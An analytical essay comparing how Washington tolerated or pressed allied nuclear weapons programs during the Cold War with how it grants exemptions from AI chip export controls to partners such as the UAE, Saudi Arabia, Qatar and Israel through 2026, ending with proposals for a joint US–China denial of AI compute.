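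The likely reaction of the client's neighbors gives a patron another reason to act. A Taiwanese bomb might have led China to attack the island, and it would have wrecked Washington's new relationship with Beijing. A South Korean bomb might have pushed Japan to reconsider its own position on nuclear weapons. Soviet officials reasoned similarly about West Germany. In his review alongside Maddux and Macdonald, the historian Leopoldo Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would "not cause any serious international tension", while a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

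American officials in 1969 expected a very bad reaction to an Israeli bomb too, but Nixon and Kissinger settled for keeping it secret. Washington did not offer South Korea and Taiwan the same terms, partly because both had ratified the NPT. A hidden arsenal would have broken the treaty, and inspectors might have exposed it, as they nearly did in Taiwan. American soldiers were also stationed near the South Korean border, so any war in which South Korea might use a bomb would have involved the United States from the first day.

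The table sets out the cases, with Taiwan and Pakistan appearing twice because Washington's treatment of them changed or had to be repeated.

| Case | What the client could withhold | Dependence on Washington | Stage of the program | Feared reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Little, once its troops had left Vietnam | Troops, arms, reactor fuel | Contract for a plant | North Korea, Japan | Cancelled the plant |
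| Taiwan, 1976–77 | Little | Defense treaty, arms, reactor fuel | Reactor and small laboratory | China | Closed the laboratory |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Little | Arms, reactor fuel | Advanced, but no bomb | China | Ended the program |
| Israel, 1969 | Little abroad, but it had strong support in the United States | Aircraft | Probably had a device | Arab states, Soviet Union | Kept the bomb secret |
| Pakistan, 1982–85 | The route to the Afghan resistance | Aid and aircraft, but China also helped | Enriching, but short of bomb material | India | Kept the aid and the program |
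| Pakistan, 1990 | Much less | Aid and aircraft | Probably had a bomb | India | Lost the aid and kept the program |

Washington's behavior best matches differences in what each client could withhold from it, if political support inside the United States is included. Every client depended heavily on the United States, so dependence alone cannot explain why Washington treated them differently. It may explain why pressure worked once Washington applied it, because South Korea and Taiwan had no one else to turn to, while Pakistan had China.

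### Rabinowitz and Miller's reply

Rabinowitz and Miller would reject the question in this form, because they think Washington opposed its friends' programs throughout and settled for limits on testing only as a second best. Hal Brands, in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald, explains that such limits are worth having because a state that has built a device may need several more years before it can deliver one in a war. A patron that has failed to prevent the bomb can therefore still influence what the client does with it.

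South Korea and Taiwan offer a test of the reply that Washington did everything it could about Israel and Pakistan. If it had, it would have tried the measures that worked elsewhere. Washington threatened its whole relationship with South Korea, and in Taiwan it sent its own experts and told the government which facilities to close. It did neither with Israel or Pakistan. American officials proposed strong measures, such as withholding the Phantoms from Israel or making Zia choose between aid and enrichment, but the presidents turned them down. The United States did oppose both programs, but it stopped well short of what it was willing to do to other friends.

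Washington's willingness to bargain also varied by president, according to Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*. In the book, Nixon and Reagan strike bargains fairly readily and Carter is more reluctant. These differences are less visible in the article, where nonproliferation looks like a steady priority. Nuti, who is skeptical of the article and prefers the book, thinks Washington reused the Israeli arrangement because it had more urgent concerns, such as Soviet activity in the Middle East, southern Africa and Afghanistan.

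His reading fits Reagan better than it fits Carter. Carter's officials first cut off Pakistan's aid and turned to limits on testing only when that failed, which is the order Rabinowitz and Miller describe. Reagan began with limits and never seriously tried anything else.

### The client's choice and the patron's

Verdier models what it takes to make a state give up the bomb. His model has a single patron, representing the nuclear powers together, and two rival states that each decide whether to arm. The intensity of the rivalry is z, and the cost of building weapons is c. If only one state arms, it gains z but pays c, while its rival loses z. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each loses c. If neither arms, both get zero.

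The patron offers each state a reward, a, for joining the treaty and disarming, and threatens a penalty, d, for staying out. Suppose the rival stays out. A state that joins gets a − z, and a state that refuses gets −c − d. Joining is at least as good when

a + d ≥ z − c

If the rival joins instead, the state gets a by joining and z − c − d by refusing, so the condition is the same. The reward and penalty together must therefore make up for what the state would have gained by arming alone. The patron must also deter the state from joining and then cheating, which Verdier handles with a separate penalty.

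Verdier concludes that the patron should sort states into three groups. States with little to gain from the bomb will join the treaty for its own benefits. States with more to gain need a private deal, and he puts South Korea and Taiwan here. States with the most to gain would demand too much, so the patron leaves them out and punishes them. The model fits the first two groups well. Israel and Pakistan belong in the third, but the United States sold them fighter aircraft instead of punishing them. The model cannot explain this because the patron in it wants nothing from a client except disarmament.

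Once the client's other uses are counted, a patron has reason to press when the chance of success multiplied by the harm averted is greater than the value of the services put at risk plus the burden of enforcement. The example below applies this to Pakistan with invented numbers, on a scale where a Pakistani bomb does 100 units of harm to American interests.

| | Before the invasion | During the Afghan war | After the Soviet withdrawal |
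|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that pressure works | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Expected harm averted | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Services put at risk | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Cost of enforcement | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of pressing | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Better choice | Press | Tolerate | Press |

During the war in Afghanistan, a Pakistani bomb is as harmful to Washington as before, and pressure is as likely to prevent it. Washington stops applying pressure only because Pakistan can now withhold something much more valuable. It resumes when the war ends, even though pressure is by then less likely to work.

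The figure of 60 depends on how likely Zia was to close the supply route if pressed. It could represent a route worth 80 and a 75 percent chance of closure. If the chance were only 20 percent, the expected loss of services would be 16, the total expected loss would be 26, and pressing would again be slightly better. The CIA's analysts and Kenneth Adelman disagreed over roughly this question, though Adelman also thought pressure was more likely to work. A client therefore benefits from looking willing to hurt itself, and the patron has to guess whether it really is.

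Suppose that Washington could instead strike a bargain like the one Rabinowitz and Miller describe, in which a promise not to test would avert 40 units of harm and Washington would lose almost nothing by obtaining it. Before the invasion, this bargain is better than pressing Pakistan to stop altogether, which brings an expected net gain of 15. In South Korea, pressing was much more likely to succeed. With an 80 percent chance of success and the same losses, it brings an expected net gain of 65, well above the bargain's 40. This may be why Carter's officials were ready to settle for limits in Pakistan six months before Soviet troops arrived, and why nobody made South Korea a similar offer.

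### Collusion between the superpowers

What a patron stands to lose by coercing a client also depends on its rival. Coe and Jane Vaynman model superpower cooperation as a game with two superpowers and many other states. The other states choose whether to go without the bomb, and the superpowers choose whether to coerce, at some loss to themselves, the few that want one regardless of what the others do.

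The model combines two older explanations of the NPT. One treats the treaty as a grand bargain, in which states give up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The other treats it as a cartel, through which the nuclear powers force an unequal arrangement on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty depends on both willing compliance and coercion. The superpowers can coerce only a few states, so most must comply willingly, and most will do so only if someone restrains the few that would not.

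Coe and Vaynman call this joint enforcement collusion because the superpowers agreed on it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on certain other states. They think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty as early as the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb.

To test the model, they collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke its rules. They report that the reactions support their predictions, and conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, a larger effect than earlier studies had found. Their historical evidence includes joint pressure on states outside the treaty and the superpowers' refusal to help each other's client states get nuclear weapons.

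The South Korean and Taiwanese cases are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence for it. Moscow offered neither government any nuclear help, but it was unlikely to help such strongly anti-communist governments anyway. Pakistan is more informative because its help came from China, which had not joined the treaty. The agreement between Washington and Moscow did little to restrain China, which had its own reasons to arm Pakistan.

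Besides his doubts about the treaty's origins, Nuti has two objections to Coe and Vaynman's model. He thinks it divides states too neatly into those with the bomb and those without, leaving out those that stay close to having one. He also thinks it ignores history, since it cannot explain why a superpower was lenient with some states and not others, or changed its mind about the same state. The second objection seems right about exemptions. Coe and Vaynman explain why there were few nuclear states overall, and a general pattern of enforcement can hold despite several exceptions. But explaining the exceptions requires knowing what each patron wanted from each client.

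Historians also disagree about whether having two superpowers helped prevent proliferation. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the Cold War gave hold-outs opportunities to escape superpower pressure, and that American nonproliferation policy became much stronger once the Soviet Union was no longer a rival. The cut-off of aid to Pakistan in 1990 is an early example.

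### Competition among suppliers

Gheorghe's theory has three kinds of participant: buyers who want a bomb or the means to build one quickly, suppliers who compete to sell them nuclear technology, and "thwarters", the great powers that try to restrict the sales. Suppliers care most about market share, so a buyer can play them off against each other to get better equipment, a lower price and looser conditions. Even a supplier negotiating alone knows that the buyer could go elsewhere.

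In her account, how well the great powers can restrict the market depends on how many of them there are and how bitterly they compete. A single dominant power does best, several do worst, and two fall in between and do better when their rivalry is milder. She counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, a period in which another state gave them up.

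South Korea's purchase of a French reprocessing plant came just as the main nuclear suppliers, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Canada, began meeting in 1975 to coordinate their export rules. This helped Washington, because it could press the sellers as well as the buyer, and few companies could supply a reprocessing plant. The same French company had also agreed to build one for Pakistan. France dropped that project in 1978 under American pressure, but by then A. Q. Khan was buying ordinary-looking centrifuge parts from many smaller firms, and hundreds of such shipments were much harder to stop than the sale of one plant.

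Supplier competition therefore explains well why pressure succeeded or failed, but not why Washington stopped using it. France had finished its main work at Dimona before Nixon took office, so by 1969 the United States had no supplier left to block, but it could still have withheld Phantom jets from Israel.

The competition has since become harder to control. Anderson and colleagues, citing Miller and Tristan Volpe, report that the United States has supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, and Russia and China 19. In 2014 Washington wanted Vietnam to give up enrichment in a binding agreement, but had to accept a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions.

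### What a handful of cases can show

More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, according to *Durable institution under fire*, but few were clients whose patron had to choose between stopping the program and tolerating it. The main US cases are West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. With six cases and at least five plausible explanations, comparing outcomes cannot show how much each explanation contributed. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) uses a larger set of cases and codes each state's security threat, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it got from allies. This helps explain which states seek a bomb, but it is less useful for explaining which clients' programs a patron will tolerate, because a patron's need for a client is much harder to code without knowing the outcome.

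The explanations are also hard to separate. South Korea and Taiwan both depended on Washington, had little they could withhold from it, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and relied on foreign plants, and any of these could have been decisive. The cases also leave out clients that never started a program because they expected their patron to object, so they probably make pressure look less successful than it was.

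Changes within a single case are better evidence. From 1979 to 1982, Pakistan kept the same rival, the same laboratory and much the same ambitions, but it became far more useful to Washington because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, for reasons unrelated to Pakistan's bomb. American aid rose too. Both Pakistan's usefulness and the aid fell after the war ended, although by then its nuclear program had also advanced. These two changes make it fairly likely that a client's usefulness affects how its patron treats it. They don't show how useful a client must be for its patron to tolerate a nuclear program, and they are weak evidence about Israel, whose usefulness to Washington didn't rise and fall in a comparable way.

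Russia is a recent, similar case. It helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and supported United Nations sanctions on North Korea, but it began buying weapons from both countries after invading Ukraine in 2022. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* reports that Russia's dependence on these purchases has made it increasingly resistant to pressure on either country. However, Russian cooperation had begun to weaken in 2018, when the United States left the Iran agreement, so here too, need for weapons explains only part of the change.

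## Exemptions in AI chip controls, 2022 to December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement to withhold AI chips from other countries. The United States restricts exports on its own, and its main target is China. Most other countries come under the American controls because Chinese companies might obtain chips sold there or rent them where they are. Reagan's officials worried about what Pakistan would build with its centrifuges, while American officials today seem to worry less about what the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia will do with AI chips than about who else might use them.

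### The first controls, 2022–23

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued its first rules on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS later said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. In October 2023 it extended the license requirement to 43 countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS wanted to stop China from getting around the first rules through other countries and firms.

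BIS chose these countries using groups that already existed in its regulations, not because of their AI programs. The groups included D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5, for countries under an American arms embargo. The UAE needed licenses because it was in D:4. A country in one of these groups did not need them if it also belonged to A:5 or A:6, which cover friendlier countries.

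The requirement amounted to a ban on large orders from Gulf buyers. Wilkins, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes that before the 2025 approvals the US government prohibited major exports of AI chips to the Gulf states because it feared China would get the chips.

BIS also tried to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign branches. Since November 2023 any company with its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau has needed a license, wherever it operates. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 (Wise 2026, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*). But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a foreign data center that someone else owned, and BIS did not restrict this directly until November 2026.

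### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, compares it to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War. The rule divided the world into three groups:

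- A group led by the United States had almost unrestricted access. It contained 18 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes had no access.
- Dozens of countries in between, including Israel, Poland, India and the UAE, had a national cap on the total computing power they could import.

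The Commerce Department could exempt a company in a middle country from the cap by certifying it as a trusted user. The company could then obtain more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed to its entire country. To qualify, it had to tighten its compliance and reassess its business with embargoed countries.

Israel and Poland's placement in the middle group is surprising, because Poland is a NATO ally and the United States had been arming Israel for decades. The United States exempted the 18 countries in the top group but was prepared to ration chips to other partners whose defense it was supporting.

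On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so it is unknown whether the caps would have survived the partners' complaints. BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

The withdrawal removed Poland's cap but helped the Gulf states less, because most Middle Eastern countries still needed licenses under the 2023 rules. Each Gulf government now had to bargain separately with Washington, and no published quota limited what it could request or what Trump could grant.

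### 35,000 chips each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati AI company G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, so selling to these companies was close to selling to the two governments. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

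The main worry was China. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* describes months of negotiations, partly about this risk. G42 had earlier promised to divest from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and Humain promised not to buy Huawei equipment. People familiar with the agreements said the terms included measures to prevent diversion, but they would not describe the security conditions on the chips, so outsiders can't judge how strict those conditions were.

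The UAE and Saudi Arabia were also offering money. The UAE had pledged in March to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the Saudi crown prince was in Washington that week to deepen economic ties. Some Trump administration officials still objected because both countries had kept close links with Beijing.

The approvals were small compared with what the buyers wanted. The same day, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

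The administration soon approved many more chips for China itself, though less powerful ones. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judged license applications for certain chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, according to records a congressional committee released in November 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). That is more than twelve times the number BIS had approved for G42 and Humain together.

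Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military. The approvals covered chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. China may have received few of them, since Mathur notes that the records mark several of the largest orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips.

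These licenses make the Gulf exemptions harder to interpret. During the Cold War, Washington relaxed its nuclear rules for clients but not for rivals. In 2026 it was also relaxing its chip rules for China, its rival, so the Gulf exemptions may partly reflect a general wish to sell chips rather than special treatment of partners.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The UAE later got better terms than any other Gulf state. BIS published them in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), and they took effect on 10 July. BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) to A:5, which includes the closest US export-control partners.

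An exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) lets exporters ship many military items, satellites and civilian goods with military uses to countries in A:5 without applying for a license each time. For the UAE, BIS limited the exception to the government and to companies that BIS approves.

The treatment of AI chips is more restrictive than the move to A:5 suggests. Under its enforcement policy, BIS does not require licenses for chips going to A:5 countries, so the move alone would have freed the whole UAE. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE anyway and listed who could ignore it:

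| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | None |
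| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | None |

Even the companies on the list still need a license for certain prohibited users and uses, so press reports that called the UAE "license-free" went too far, as the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) also notes. But the list covers the companies that matter most to the UAE's AI plans, and the July rule set no number of chips, whereas G42 had needed permission for a fixed number in November 2025.

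BIS was unusually open about its reasons for the decision. It wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American war on Iran. It also cited the UAE's investments of over $1 trillion in the United States, its position as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and its work on export controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the rule to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran.

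The war cannot fully explain the exemption, because the UAE was already on its way to one. The United States and the UAE had agreed on a framework for technology cooperation in May 2025, and BIS presented the easier access to chips as consistent with that framework. The war probably made the final terms more generous or helped them through the bureaucracy.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in the same position in November 2025. According to EnterpriseAM, a regional business news service, Saudi Arabia still has only a license that Washington can revoke, while the UAE's status is written into the regulations. June Park, a political economist it interviewed, points to two differences. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status it shares only with India, and BIS has an export control officer there who works with the Emirati authorities. She doubts that links to China explain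 the gap, since Congress has worried about both countries' links.

Her explanation is plausible, but the Trump family's financial interests may also have played a part. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals and promised to investigate if they won control of Congress. The timing of the purchase doesn't prove that it did. The UAE had several things to offer Washington at once, and nobody outside the administration can say which mattered most.

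### Becoming an American company

In its explanation of the July rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. It did not define the phrase. The text of the regulation does not contain this condition or mention nationality. It has an expiry date, which applies unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

American export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language. The language could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or placing sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

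EnterpriseAM gives three possible reasons for the deadline. Washington may want a chance to review the approval in case AI technology leaks to China. It may want leverage over the $1.4 trillion investment pledge. Or it may want an American stake in a promising company, as it did with Intel. The first two seem more likely, because the text allows BIS to renew the approval whether or not the companies change nationality. An end date lets Washington reward help in a war and reconsider afterwards, much as Congress's time-limited waiver for Pakistan did in the 1980s.

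Complying would make it harder for the UAE to sell "sovereign AI". G42 sells this to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they can use its computers and keep legal control over their data. If G42 were an American company, it would have to hand over data to US law enforcement under a warrant, wherever it stored the data.

The UAE also has leverage over Washington. It hosts American military bases, which have become more important since the war began, and it has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft owns shares in G42 and wants it to keep its chips. Washington could cut off the supply in April 2027, but American companies would bear some of the loss.

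### Tighter rules for others in November 2026

Other friendly countries were treated much less favorably than the UAE. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considered these countries more likely than most to let chips reach prohibited users. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS can add more countries.

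Thailand was restricted even though it is a US treaty ally. The risk of diversion may be a good reason to restrict these five countries, but it doesn't fully explain why the UAE was treated better. In the July rule, BIS described the UAE as a global logistics hub and acknowledged that smuggling networks might use it to divert sensitive goods. The UAE had persuaded Washington that it was managing this risk, and it had also helped in a war.

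American companies are exempt in all five countries if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. This exemption has been more consistent than those for partner governments. Microsoft and Oracle received approval to use advanced chips in the UAE before G42 did, and eight American companies have licence-free status there with no end date.

The second part of the November rule extended the controls to rented computing power. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center anywhere abroad that will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies from China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which is small for a modern data center.

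A data center owner must also get permission if it starts renting chips to Chinese companies after the chips are delivered. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for data centers run by American companies, but it does find one for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Buyers in the UAE therefore have an exemption that lets them own chips but does not let them rent large numbers of them to China.

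The rule may not last in this form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. Congress did not pass the bill. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests that the Commerce Department was reluctant.

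It quickly had some effect. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease advanced Nvidia chips. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reportedly held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licenses.

### Qatar and Israel

A week later, on 23 November, the Commerce Department announced its largest approval for a Gulf state, an agreement with Qatar for "tens of billions of dollars" of chips (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

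Wilkins puts the number of chips for Qatar at 300,000. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centers in Qatar, and the rest to QAI, the Qatari state's AI company. QAI will therefore get at least 100,000, almost three times what G42 and Humain were each allowed a year earlier. But American companies may control two-thirds of the chips, so the total overstates how much computing power Washington is letting Qatar control.

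Qatar and Saudi Arabia are both Major Non-NATO Allies, so Qatar's formal status does not explain the size of the deal. The timing suggests officials saw no conflict between tightening the rules and making exceptions to them. Restricting rentals to China first may even have made a large sale to a partner easier to defend.

Shortly afterwards, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, which was a company plan rather than a government approval. Wrobel's *Nvidia and partners to deploy over 200,000 AI chips at data centers* names the buyers as Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, which build and rent out AI data centers. JNS's *NVIDIA to deploy more than 200,000 GPUs across Israeli AI data centers* describes the project as commercial and does not report any direct role for the Israeli government.

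Reports of the deal do not mention an American license, and Israel may not have needed one. Earlier versions of the regulations put Israel in Group A:6, whose members do not need a license for these chips even if they are also in D:4. If that is still so, Israel has been exempt since 2023, apart from the few months when the diffusion rule was due to cap its imports, without any public bargain like the UAE's.

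The Israeli government has set a national target of about 300,000 chips. Around 100,000 would serve domestic needs, including universities, start-ups and the defense sector. JNS notes that the target has no budget or timetable, and the 200,000 chips in Nvidia's announcement will arrive in stages over four years, so Israel's supply could be much smaller than the target.

Israel can apparently buy American AI chips freely, but since November 2026 its companies have had less freedom to have their own designs made. Under the new rule, factories abroad need a license to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorized the company that designed them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status.

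### What China supplies to its partners

China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Such a partnership could involve anything from training courses to a data center, so the number of agreements is a poor measure of how much computing power China provides.

There is little evidence of how many AI chips China supplies abroad. EnterpriseAM reports that Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, but this does not show how many chips the service uses or who rents them. There is also no Chinese figure to compare with the 35,000 chips for G42 or the 300,000 for Qatar. China may still supply many chips, but any claim about Chinese exemptions rests on much weaker evidence than claims about American ones.

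There are some indirect signs that China has few of the best chips to spare. American companies applied to sell it 3.4 million chips in six months, and Moonshot AI was willing to pay $150 million to lease Nvidia chips it could not buy. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, claimed in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chip industry, but he had an interest in making American controls look successful. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop Chinese alternatives. Chinese chips may be good enough for many partners.

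Chinese companies also publish open models, which anyone can download and run. A partner can use them without an exemption from the Chinese government, and the developer cannot take them back after publication. The partner still needs chips to run the models on a large scale, so open models reduce its dependence on foreign computing power but do not end it.

Washington has tried to make Chinese chips less attractive. When BIS dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export controls. G42's and Humain's promises about Huawei served the same purpose, but they were limited, since Saudi Arabia still had Huawei's cloud service when Humain received its approval.

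American controls also leave China as the obvious legal seller of advanced chips to some countries. The restricted list includes Belarus, Cambodia, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). China's record of selling chips to these countries, or refusing to, would be a better test of its policy than the partnerships it announces.

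### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. At the September meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Experts interviewed by VOA expected the channel to deal mainly with accidents and attacks, and did not expect talks on technological cooperation or on governing AI as a whole. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which to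 share.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US–China relationship could support. He argued that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule came into force. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over the restrictions. The two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The next day, Bessent told an interviewer that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips, and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,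 2026).

The reported results of the talks include nothing about other countries' access to chips. The two leaders may have discussed it privately, but Bessent's comments on chips concerned China's own access, including the computing power that its companies rent abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump did raise Iran's nuclear program, telling Xi that they both had an interest in ensuring that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon".

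Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their main remaining business was tariffs and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

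## Would a joint US–China denial of AI compute exempt partners?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed jointly withholding AI chips from other countries, though researchers have drafted agreements of this kind. The Cold War cases give some idea of how patrons behave when a rule would hurt a partner they need. If the two governments did agree, both would probably try to spare some partners, more likely through light inspection or data centers run by US or Chinese companies than through an open waiver.

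### What the proposals ask of third states

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want to stop anyone from building AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any state could join. The main rules are:

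- Nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
- Members may normally buy AI chips, and non-members normally may not.
- An executive council, at first just the United States and China, makes decisions by consensus.

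The two leading powers would obey the same training limit as everyone else, whereas the NPT let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. A partner that joined could keep buying chips, so the UAE would not need a waiver. China would have better access to chips than it does now, because Washington would find it hard to keep its current restrictions on a fellow member. A partner might still want to get chips without joining, avoid inspections, or train larger models than the limit allows.

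Scher and colleagues think AI leaves no room for exceptions like Israel and Pakistan, because a single superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their draft has no special category for allies, but it leaves several ways to favor one:

- The technical body that runs the agreement may allow larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects.
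- Inspectors may get less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centers. The drafters concede that other members might think this unfair.
- Inspectors may visit a suspected secret site only if the whole council agrees. The United States could therefore block a visit to Israel, and China a visit to Pakistan.

The veto over inspections is probably the most serious of these. Members promise not to impede reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence elsewhere, which goes further than the NPT's ban on helping a weapons program. A patron that blocked an inspection might be breaking that promise, but it could also block a council ruling that it had. Blocking the inspection might also expose the partner to attack by the patron's rival, because the draft lets any member with credible evidence sabotage or bomb AI facilities on its own as a last resort. The council reviews the attack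 only afterwards.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. He expects the United States and its allies to run the system without China, so it would not be a joint denial. Friendly states would not be automatically exempt. He predicts that the UAE and Saudi Arabia "could chafe" at the conditions, because they had no effective regulation of the most advanced AI at the time. A state that later met the safeguards could buy again. The weakness is that the United States and its allies would also write the safeguards, and could make them easy for a partner to meet.

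*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses more on terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use AI to hack computer systems or design viruses. It proposes that governments keep inventories of chips and check where they are. A friendly government that guarded its chips well would not be a target, so it would hardly need an exemption. Washington and Beijing might agree on this more easily than on limits on each other's partners. They would still have to decide which governments count as rogue, and Washington's list would presumably include Iran and North Korea, both of which have ties to China.

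### Which partners could get an exemption

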